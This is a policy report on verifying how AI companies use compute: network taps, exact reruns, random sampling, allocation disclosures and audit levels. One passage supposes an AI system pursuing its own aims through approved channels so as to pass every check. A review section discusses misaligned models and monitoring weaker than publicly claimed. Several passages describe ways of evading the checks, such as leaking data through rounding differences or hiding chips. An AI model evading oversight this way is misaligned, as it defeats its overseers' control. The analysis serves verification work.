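Both versions are meant to stop the results of secret computing from getting out, but neither directly stops the computing itself. For work that stays inside, the working paper offers an optional memory check. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it within a tight deadline. A machine that returns them in time has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours.

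### Reruns that differ for innocent reasons

Reruns are only useful if honest work gives the same result twice. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step and rounds it to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. AI chips do billions of additions in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together.

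Cankaya would have the company record whatever determines the order of the calculation: the type of chip, the exact version of the model, how the company divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment during inference. With these details, the checking computers can repeat the calculation in the same order, even on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this with a program that imitates the chip's rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The program is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

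A verifier could accept small differences instead. DiFR, a statistical test, estimates whether a piece of text probably came from the declared model even if the last digits don't match. But a company could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes that the chips run at full capacity and that the cheater controls every answer. Even so, this is by far the largest leak they found, and it makes exact reruns much more valuable than approximate ones.

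Exact reruns of inference seem feasible. Cankaya and colleagues note that many popular inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model with little apparent loss of speed. Training is harder to rerun exactly because each step depends on all the earlier ones and runs on many more chips.

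### How many checks are enough

The arithmetic of random checks in the zero-knowledge design works for reruns too. If a share *p* of workloads break the rules and the verifier makes *n* checks, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of workloads break the rules, 3,000 checks catch at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

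| Checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of workloads break the rules | Chance of a catch if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 99.995% |

As in ballot audits, the sample doesn't have to grow with the total. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. Three thousand checks would cover one request in 5.7 million and still give the 95 percent in the table. Repeating the audits makes detection more likely. With 1,000 checks a day, a company that broke the rules in 0.1 percent of its work would have a 37 percent chance of going undetected on the first day and less than a 0.1 percent chance of going undetected for a week.

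The formula assumes that the checking software detects every violation it examines. If the software missed half of them, 3,000 checks would have only a 78 percent chance of catching a violation.

A more serious limit is that random sampling would probably miss rare violations. If the company misused its model for just 100 of the 17 billion daily requests, the chance that 3,000 checks would find any of them would be about one in 57,000. Random sampling can therefore enforce a rule against secret training, which takes a great deal of computing, far better than a rule against helping someone design a biological weapon, where a handful of conversations could be enough.

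The unit of sampling also matters. If a large training job and a short customer request each count as one workload, a company could do a lot of forbidden computing in a tiny share of its workloads. Cankaya favours small units, such as a single pass through the model, which make the share of workloads a better guide to the share of computing.

The same calculation makes zero-knowledge proofs look more practical, even though they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05 percent of the fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. However, the system proves an approximation of the chips' arithmetic, so Cankaya treats proofs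 as a replacement for the checking room if they mature.

### When cheating does not pay

A company or state that wants to go on looking compliant will weigh what it could gain by cheating against the risk of getting caught. Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

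Suppose a secret training run would be worth $1 billion to a company. If the chance of detection is 95 percent, the cost of being caught has to exceed about $1.05 billion to deter it. If the verifier does only 300 checks and the chance falls to 26 percent, the cost has to exceed $3.9 billion. A regulator can make up for weak detection with heavier penalties, but only up to the largest penalty it can actually impose.

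This condition also means the system doesn't have to be perfect, because a cheater who needs to stay hidden has to get past every layer of checking every time. However, a state could build a copy of the equipment and practice in secret until it found a reliable way to evade the checks.

Between states, the penalty for cheating and the gain from it are both hard to quantify. Being caught might end the agreement and start a race that the cheater would rather avoid. If a government believed that a few months of secret work would give it a decisive military advantage, no available penalty might be large enough to deter it. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond, so a verifier that stores hashes for years still needs to check some of them every week.

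### Fault or bad faith

A penalty deters violations only if the verifier is willing to declare them. Suppose investigators dismissed half of all genuine detections as equipment faults. The effective chance of detection would fall from 95 to about 48 percent, and the penalty needed to deter the $1 billion violation would double to $2.1 billion.

Hardware faults will be common in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from this that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day. Most would be obvious crashes, but some would change a result without causing a crash, which would make an honest operator's records look false.

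The rate of such faults limits what a verifier can conclude from a check. If one honest rerun in 1,000 failed to match, an audit of 3,000 reruns would produce three false alarms on average. A company that broke the rules in 0.1 percent of its work would produce about six alarms, three false and three genuine. But an honest company would produce six or more by chance in about one audit in twelve, so a verifier couldn't reliably distinguish the two companies with a single audit. If only one honest rerun in 100,000 failed, the honest company would have a 3 percent chance of raising any alarm, so an alarm would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

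In the working paper, the kind of failure already gives investigators something to go on.

| What goes wrong | Possible explanations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't supply traffic that matches a hash | Altered or missing records | The company fails the check |
| The rerun doesn't reproduce the recorded output | A false declaration, wrong technical details or a fault in the equipment | Investigation |
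| The checking computers disagree with one another | A fault or sabotage in one of them, possibly the verifier's own | The room releases nothing, and an investigation begins |

Cankaya wants both sides to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, with the company disclosing more at each step. The paper doesn't say what the steps should be. The first could be another rerun on fresh hardware, which would resolve a mismatch caused by a fault in the checking room. The next could be to check a larger sample of work from the same servers and the same week. That sample should contain more mismatches if the company falsified the record of a long training run, but not if the first mismatch came from a stray bit flip.

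### Objections from commenters

One reader who commented on the draft online pointed out that the scheme needs a chip-tracking system that both sides trust, because a government could otherwise build a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important, but replied that it is outside the scope of the paper and that its solutions look more political than technical. This design therefore needs the registries and inspections described in the previous section to be in place first.

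Another reader thought that exact reruns demanded much more than the draft implied. Every library, compiler and piece of custom code would have to behave identically, and any update could break this. The burden would also fall on honest companies, giving them a reason to keep serious work off monitored machines. Cankaya answered that identical results are already normal for inference under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Elsewhere, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. This seems sensible, but it leaves a gap in training, which is where the compute thresholds in current laws apply.

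A third objection is that training can be spread over several data centres, and the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya would tap the links at random, so that the company doesn't know which one the verifier is recording, but doubts the problem will matter soon because the largest planned clusters should make multi-site training unnecessary. That is true only for companies that want to use one large site. Rahman's calculation about spreading a run over many small sites concerned developers with a reason to avoid large ones.

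The most difficult objection is about judging what a request was for. Checking that a model is on an approved list has a definite answer, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud takes judgement, and the draft would have AI inspectors do it. Two readers warned that these inspectors would raise many false alarms. A cheater could then keep its violations below the usual level of false alarms, and the verifier would learn to ignore the alarms. The draft lists the inspectors' accuracy, and how well they resist text written to mislead them, as open research questions. Until someone measures their error rates, the 95 percent in the sampling table applies only to rules with definite answers.

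One reader noted that the draft considers only human cheaters. An AI system that pursued its own aims through approved channels would produce traffic that matched every hash, and penalties might not deter it.

### Cost and the state of the prototypes

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For $4 billion of hardware, that means less than $400 million, and ideally less than $40 million.

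The taps should fit within this. Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside cables would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, and taps on the internal cables between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. If the $4 billion of hardware sat in a data centre that cost $5 billion in total, the outside taps would cost less than $500,000 and the internal ones between $10 million and $75 million. The lower figure assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the customer traffic, which nobody has confirmed by measuring a real AI data centre. Neither figure includes the checking room, the stored records or the guards.

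Nobody has built the whole system. Its separate parts are at different stages:

- *Taps and splitters* are commercial products, but splitting a beam weakens it, and engineers still have to find out whether the fastest internal links can tolerate the loss.
- *The gateway* exists as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, and a typical outside link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built a device that cleans traffic at that speed, though only for a single owner who trusts it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.
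- *Recomputation* is at the pilot stage. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design is building a system that combines taps with the DiFR test on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on memory wiping and the hashing of network traffic.
- *Attack testing* has started. The same article describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team decides how to attack the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures.
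- *AI inspectors* exist as a demonstration. Cankaya reports that Hausenloy and Li built one that reads data such as power use and temperature and judges whether a machine was training or doing inference.

Amodo's article gives no results from the pilot or the testbed, so the error rates of a working system are unknown. One rack is also much smaller and simpler than a data centre with 100,000 chips, where faults, software updates and traffic from many customers would all occur at once. The workshop report *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes growing interest in small demonstrations, but also possible conflicts between taps and the strictest security standards, which call for encrypted traffic. The gateway could record traffic in encrypted form if the company kept the keys for later checks.

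A simpler method, which may be ready sooner, is to use a device that limits the speed of the links between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so such a limit could block large training runs and still let the chips answer customers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which these limits distinguished training from inference, and says that Amodo has built a prototype that limits the links of individual server trays. MIRI describes network taps as the more involved approach. A speed limit can't show which model is running or what customers do with it, but it doesn't require reruns, a manifest or a checking room. One commenter on Cankaya's draft argued for starting with cheap, coarse checks like this and making them more precise later.

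### What a layperson can follow

In this design, the company seals its records before it knows which ones the verifier will open, and each side repeats the work on its own computer. The main idea is easy to explain, but much of what makes it reliable is harder to judge.

| Part of the design | What a layperson can follow | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The company can't change its records after the hashes leave | Whether the taps cover every way out of the building |
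| Splitters | Both sides receive the same light | Whether anyone has altered a particular splitter |
| Cross-checks | No result counts unless every side's computer gives it | Whether the computers share a flaw |
| Sampling | The verifier chooses at random, and more checks catch more | Whether the sampled units represent the computing fairly |
| Reruns | The same job should give the same answer | Why an honest job sometimes doesn't |
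| Judging forbidden uses | What the rule forbids | How often the AI inspector is wrong |

The design does very well on the rule that each side should be able to inspect the parts. It also comes close to software independence, the property that lets a paper ballot expose a faulty counting machine, because an error in one side's software would show up as a disagreement. Laypeople can choose the experts they rely on. A legislator needs to trust only the engineers who built and ran their own side's computer, not the other country's engineers or a few hundred cryptographers.

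This approach does badly on the rule about using few parts. A complete installation would have taps, splitters, one-way links, signal repeaters, three sets of computers, AI inspectors and guards, and few people will be able to keep track of them all. A regulator could still announce the result in plain terms: "We reran 3,000 randomly chosen jobs from the declared machines, and all of them matched. If one job in 1,000 had been false, we would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. We did not search for undeclared machines." If one of the 3,000 fails to match, the regulator won't be able to explain the result as clearly until the two sides have written down how they will tell whether a mismatch is a fault or a deliberate false declaration.

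## Compute allocation reports that outsiders can read

Network taps and reruns test individual jobs. A legislator or journalist is more likely to start with a broader question, such as how much computing went into a new model or what share of a company's capacity goes to research. Companies already keep many of these figures, so they could publish them without installing new equipment.

### Training compute, model by model

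The simplest report gives one number for each model, the FLOP used to train it. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) and two colleagues at the statistics website Our World in Data argue that AI companies should have to publish this number. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026), one of those colleagues, adds that companies already need it for their reports to regulators and could release it the same day.

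Without such reports, the public depends on estimates by Epoch AI, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If the estimate for a model is 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or 3 × 10²⁷, three times the highest cap in the proposed international agreements. Ritchie notes that researchers have no estimate for half the models, including almost every leading model of the past year.

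Bachler wants the number mainly to find out what drives AI progress. Suppose a company's new model is far better than its last one. If it took ten times as much compute, repeating the improvement will take more chips, factories and power plants, which take years to build. If both models took the same amount, the improvement came from better methods, which could keep arriving much faster and leave governments less time to react.

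A compute figure for each model leaves out the experiments behind it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A company could therefore spend much of its capacity on finding better methods without that work appearing in any model's figure.

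Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some kinds of training add more capability per unit of compute than others. One example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length. The compute figure would also still be self-reported.

### From one model to the whole company

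A *verified compute allocation disclosure* (VCAD) is a regular public report, checked by an outside auditor, of how a company divides its compute among uses. In November, Lifland argued for such reports in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). A week later, Dean and Larsen explained how a company could produce one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Lifland, Dean and Larsen all want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. The reports would show competitors and the public that a company had done so.

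Partial versions of these reports already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers compute allocation, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. Its estimate covers one week and puts safety work at about 6 percent of research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company had spent $8.9 billion on compute in half a year, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers.

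A reader can't combine these figures directly. The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so if research took two thirds of the company's compute, safety work would be 4 percent of the total. The filing's breakdown is in dollars, which may not match the breakdown of compute because a company may pay very different prices for an hour on different chips.

Dean and Larsen's procedure would put everything in one unit and one total:

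1. *Log every job.* Each entry has the job's GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the company also records the owner, the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that it started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange will feed into training.
2. *Convert the chips.* The company turns hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
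3. *Sort the jobs by use.* AI classifiers and human reviewers share this work. The company separately estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that have yet to start work.
4. *Publish the split.* A report could appear every two weeks. It would explain the method, give the conversion ratios, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate.
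5. *Audit it.* An outside auditor checks the report.

The links between jobs in the log matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a coding assistant launches a training experiment, an auditor can trace the experiment back to the assistant and count both as research. If a customer's contract forbids the company to keep their conversations, the log still records the number of tokens, but an auditor can't read what the model was doing.

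The published report would also describe about 30 research projects that the company did not count as improving capabilities, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If 10 percent of the compute in this category belonged under capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one misplaced project about 96 percent of the time. If the share were 1 percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Someone would also have to recognise the misplaced project from its description.

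Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute allocation reports through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for the figures would order thorough internal checks. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead them.

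### Reading the example split

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
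| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

A caption in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the same proposal, describes the 2 percent for customer use that feeds training as part of the 19 percent. The shares would then add up to only 98 percent. If the 2 percent is separate, they add up to 100, and adding it to the 64 percent gives the 66 percent that Dean and Larsen quote as the company's total for capabilities. Counting it separately also fits the second column, where they quote a total of 20 percent. The 1 percent in the table is the difference between that total and the 19 percent for capabilities research.

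This row could also change after publication. A company might serve customers in March and decide in September to train a model on their conversations. It would then have to correct the March report. If all the customer use in the first column was later used for training, the capabilities total would rise from 66 to 85 percent.

Even a correct split can mislead if the report omits the total. A company that keeps research at 20 percent while doubling its number of chips has doubled its research compute. Hidden chips also distort the split. Suppose a company owns 100 chips, declares 60 and truthfully reports that 12 of those, or 20 percent, do capabilities research. If the 40 undeclared chips all do capabilities research, the real share is 52 percent. The report should give total H100-equivalent hours beside the percentages, so that an auditor can compare the total with a chip registry and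 with invoices for rented capacity.

Outsiders could make a rough comparison of their own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the computing power that five leading developers use. These estimates differ from counts of the chips each developer owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity.

### Converting mixed chips

To convert a log into H100-equivalents, the company multiplies the hours on each type of chip by a ratio. That ratio could compare the chip with an H100 on how fast it does arithmetic or on how fast it fetches data from its memory. Memory speed often limits inference because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Both ratios are reasonable, but they differ a lot for some chips.

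Suppose a company serves its customers on old A100s and does research on H100s and newer B200s. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 has about 0.32 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 0.61 times its memory speed. For a B200, the ratios are about 2.3 and 2.4.

| Use and chip | GPU-hours | H100-equivalent hours, by arithmetic speed | H100-equivalent hours, by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, A100 | 1,000,000 | 320,000 | 610,000 |
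| Research, H100 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Research, B200 | 100,000 | 230,000 | 240,000 |
| **Research share** | **29%** | **62%** | **47%** |

The company could use the same log to support a claim that most of its compute goes to research or a claim that most of it goes to customers. Without any conversion, research would look like a minor activity. The choice of ratio matters because the two uses run on different chips. If every use had the same mix of chips, the ratio would cancel out and all three columns would give the same share.

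A commenter on Ritchie's post raised a similar problem with publishing FLOP, which companies can count in different ways. If a company publishes its ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, and also the unconverted hours for each type of chip, a journalist can redo the calculation. A regulator would do better to set one table of ratios for all companies before the reporting period begins. No table will suit every job, but companies then can't pick their ratios after seeing which ones give the more convenient answer.

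### Seven accounting principles

Ratios are one of many choices a company could make in its own favour. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for laws that impose duties starting at a certain cost or amount of compute. The principles were meant for the development of single models, but they also apply fairly well to allocation reports.

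| Principle | Reason | Use in an allocation report |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on development | Narrow counts make a project look cheap | Include failed experiments and the production of training data |
| Leave out free, open resources from others | Their cost is often impossible to trace, and anyone can use them | Ignore the original training of a downloaded model, but count all further work on it |
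| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Counting it would discourage caution | List it separately, with a written justification |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures are sometimes unavailable | Estimate the compute behind AI services bought from others |
| Require itemised reports | Regulators can examine each exemption and estimate | Give the auditor the jobs behind every percentage |
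| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | A developer can lower one by raising the other | Report spending beside H100-equivalent hours |
| Update the rules regularly | Methods change quickly | Revise ratios and categories on fixed dates |

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate the need for a full count. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train V3. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model.

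A company-wide report makes this kind of omission harder. DeepSeek could leave R1 out of the cost of V3, but an allocation report would have to include the chips that trained R1 somewhere, most likely under capabilities research. A company could still leave out research it does on someone else's chips. This worries Dean and Larsen, partly because it can happen without anyone lying outright. They want each report to state explicitly that the company did no such work.

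### What counts as capabilities research

Their other main worry of this kind is misclassification, because the boundary between capabilities research and other research is blurred. Dean and Larsen classify compute as capabilities compute if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Casper and colleagues use almost the same definition, exempting risk reduction only if it doesn't also improve capabilities. Three cases show how well this definition works.

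Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is capabilities research under both definitions. A safety team may do it so that the model respects the limits it receives, but it also makes the model more useful for everything else. A cap on capabilities research would therefore make this safety work compete with ordinary research for the same chips. Exempting it would be worse, because a company could then relabel much of its research as safety work. Training a model to refuse criminal requests, by contrast, is on Casper and colleagues' list of exempt activities. The two kinds of training might run the same code on different data, so an auditor would have to look at the data to tell them apart.

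*Testing a model for dangerous abilities.* Casper and colleagues also exempt tests for national-security risks. But when researchers test how well a model finds flaws in software, they also learn where the model is weak, and they may train it to do better. The log records which chips ran the test but not who used the results. A workable rule would exempt the test only if researchers never use its results to guide training, but an auditor would need interviews and internal documents to check that. If the tests take little compute, the classification hardly affects the total.

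Work that reduces the chip time needed to run a model belongs under capabilities research, even though engineers may see it as product work. If they halve the chip time that each customer's answer takes, the same improvement would also speed up the company's own coding agents and any training in which a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem. Work on the layout of the company's app would not count as capabilities research.

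In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little in doubtful cases like these. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies reframe their work to get around it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Their full proposal exempts narrow kinds of safety and product work, but regulators could drop those exemptions if auditors found them too hard to judge. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would be simpler still, but then a cap would also limit safety research and customers' access to the models.

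The boundary matters more once a limit applies. In the first column of the example split, moving half of the other research into capabilities would raise the capabilities total from 66 to 68 percent, which few readers would care about. In the second column, the same change would raise the total from 20 to 25.5 percent, more than a quarter above the reported figure. A company under a cap would also have a much stronger reason to misclassify work.

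### How wrong the report could be

Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

Larsen and Dean based the 6 percent estimate on their reasoning about how companies might cheat and how well auditors could respond. They did not measure an error rate, which would require auditors to test real logs containing known false entries. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The 6 percent is best treated as a target for a trial.

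Whether such an error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent. That would still be far below 66 percent, and the report would be good evidence that the company had changed course. But under the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean discuss, a company could use 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research compute than the cap allows, and still appear to comply. The error is also larger than the share for other research in the first column. The report could not show whether a company had kept a promise to use 4 percent of its compute for safety.

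For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent of a year's capacity is about 53 million GPU-hours. That is enough for a training run of 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold. An allocation report accurate enough to show a change of priorities can therefore still miss a very large model.

A readable announcement would include the margin of error: "From 1 to 14 March, 20 percent of our compute went to making models more capable. The auditor estimates that the true share could be as high as 26 percent. These figures cover all the chips we own or rent, but not AI services we buy from others."

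### Do totals say anything about compliance?

The design with taps and reruns in the previous section records individual jobs because Cankaya considers totals too coarse. A training run's total compute and the split between training and inference reveal little about whether developers keep a model's reasoning readable, report models during and after training, or use only approved models. For example, a company could accurately report that it uses 51 percent of its compute to serve customers while serving all of them with an unapproved model.

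Lifland holds that nearly every proposal for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs verified records of how compute is allocated, because a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Suppose a rule makes companies wait before they use a new model for their own research. A verifier would have to check that no internal job runs the new model, that the company isn't doing the research through its public service or a competitor's, and that all the company's compute is accounted for.

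A verifier could settle none of this from the published percentages. Most of the evidence would come from the log behind them, which records the model used for each inference job. Lifland accepts that publishing the figures matters less than having verified records. Like Lifland, and for the same reason, Cankaya wants safeguards against hidden workloads as well as evidence about individual jobs. So they disagree less about what a verifier needs than about how much it can learn from a summary, which depends on the rule.

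| Rule | Does the published split test it? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 percent of compute for capabilities research | Yes, within the margin of error | A complete count of the company's compute |
| A minimum share for outside customers | Yes, within the margin of error | A complete count, and proof that the customers are real |
| No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Only if the total for capabilities research is too small for such a run | Records of individual training runs |
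| A waiting period before internal use of a new model | No | The model behind each internal job |
| Approved models only | No | Evidence that identifies the model behind every job |
| No use for fraud | No | The content of requests |

Lifland is right about rules on shares of compute, including the minimum for outside customers in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, because these rules directly restrict how a company splits its compute. Cankaya is right about rules on approved models and forbidden uses, for which the split is almost irrelevant. To check training limits and waiting periods, verifiers need a complete account of the company's compute, as Lifland argues, but the totals in that account aren't enough, as Cankaya argues.

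A domestic regulator could rely on audited logs, but a rival government would need something like Cankaya's taps. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that such tools aren't ready to deploy, though a company could start logging and sorting its jobs now.

Lifland has another reason to prefer limits on research compute to limits on training runs alone. If training runs have to wait for approval but research continues, better methods accumulate and the next approved run can use them all at once. Unlike a limit on the size of training runs, an allocation report would reveal that research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. But Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would be enough. Even an accurate report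 shows only how much compute went into research, so a company that found better methods with less compute could stay under the cap and still progress quickly.

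## External auditors and what makes them credible

Dean and Larsen's procedure for an allocation report ends with a check by an outside auditor. If the auditor confirms that 20 percent of a company's compute went to capabilities research, most readers still can't check the figure themselves. They have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which helps only if the auditor has less reason than the company to get the answer wrong and enough access to get it right.

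In an *external audit*, a body that a company does not control examines the company's claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the auditor needs standards to judge the company against and deep access to non-public information.

Several other kinds of checking resemble an audit. A self-assessment, in which the company's own staff recheck the 20 percent, can catch honest mistakes. A consultant might catch the same mistakes while helping the company log its jobs, but reports only to the company. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, but does not show where the chip-hours went. A government inspector may examine the same records as an auditor but can use legal powers to demand them, whereas a private auditor usually sees only what a contract allows.

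METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and published a summary on 1 September (METR, 2026). METR could send the model requests for ten business days, but its main evidence came from Anthropic and included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR gave an outside opinion on the model but did not audit the figures behind that opinion.

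Whether the public should believe an auditor depends on what the auditor can see, who chooses and pays it, how skilled it is, which standard it applies, what happens if it is wrong and whether it can publish its findings.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors might both report that they found no problems, even if one spent three weeks testing a single model and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reports. A higher level means the auditor saw more and took less on trust.

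| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for weeks or a few months, and some internal information | The system has no glaring problems | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems over months, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
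| AAL-3, high | All systems and relevant staff over several years, with continuous monitoring and detailed compute accounts | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

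The assurance level needed to audit a compute claim depends on the claim. AAL-1 is too low for any compute claim, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Auditing the 20 percent figure requires at least AAL-2, where the auditor receives compute allocation records and can compare them with samples of the logs, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute use is technically hard to verify and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take some claims about it on trust.

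Verifying that a company trained no model above 10²⁶ FLOP requires AAL-3, because the claim also covers runs the company has not disclosed. The auditor would still need a reliable count of the company's chips, perhaps from a registry. If a rival government made the same claim, verifying it would require AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade".

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. Auditors were therefore much closer to being able to check how a company divides its declared compute than to being able to rule out a secret training run.

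The costs in the table are very uncertain, but they are small by the industry's standards. A year's use of 100,000 chips costs about $1.75 billion at $2 per GPU-hour, so a $5 million audit would add 0.3 percent. The estimate for AAL-4 may be too low. If the auditor needed network taps on the internal cables of a $5 billion data centre, the taps alone would cost at least $10 million by Cankaya's figures.

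### What access changed

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the risks from its models and withheld some material from the public version. METR read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of causing a catastrophe.

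Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Access therefore changed their view of an important safeguard but not their overall conclusion. Their access was also fairly shallow, since they worked only from the internal report.

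A second review found a difference in emphasis between the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI in its own research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

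"Less than 2" and "1.97" can both be accurate, but they leave a reader with different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A compute report could mislead readers in a similar way if a company under a 15 percent cap announced that it had complied when its own estimate was 14.9 percent, with a margin of error of several points.

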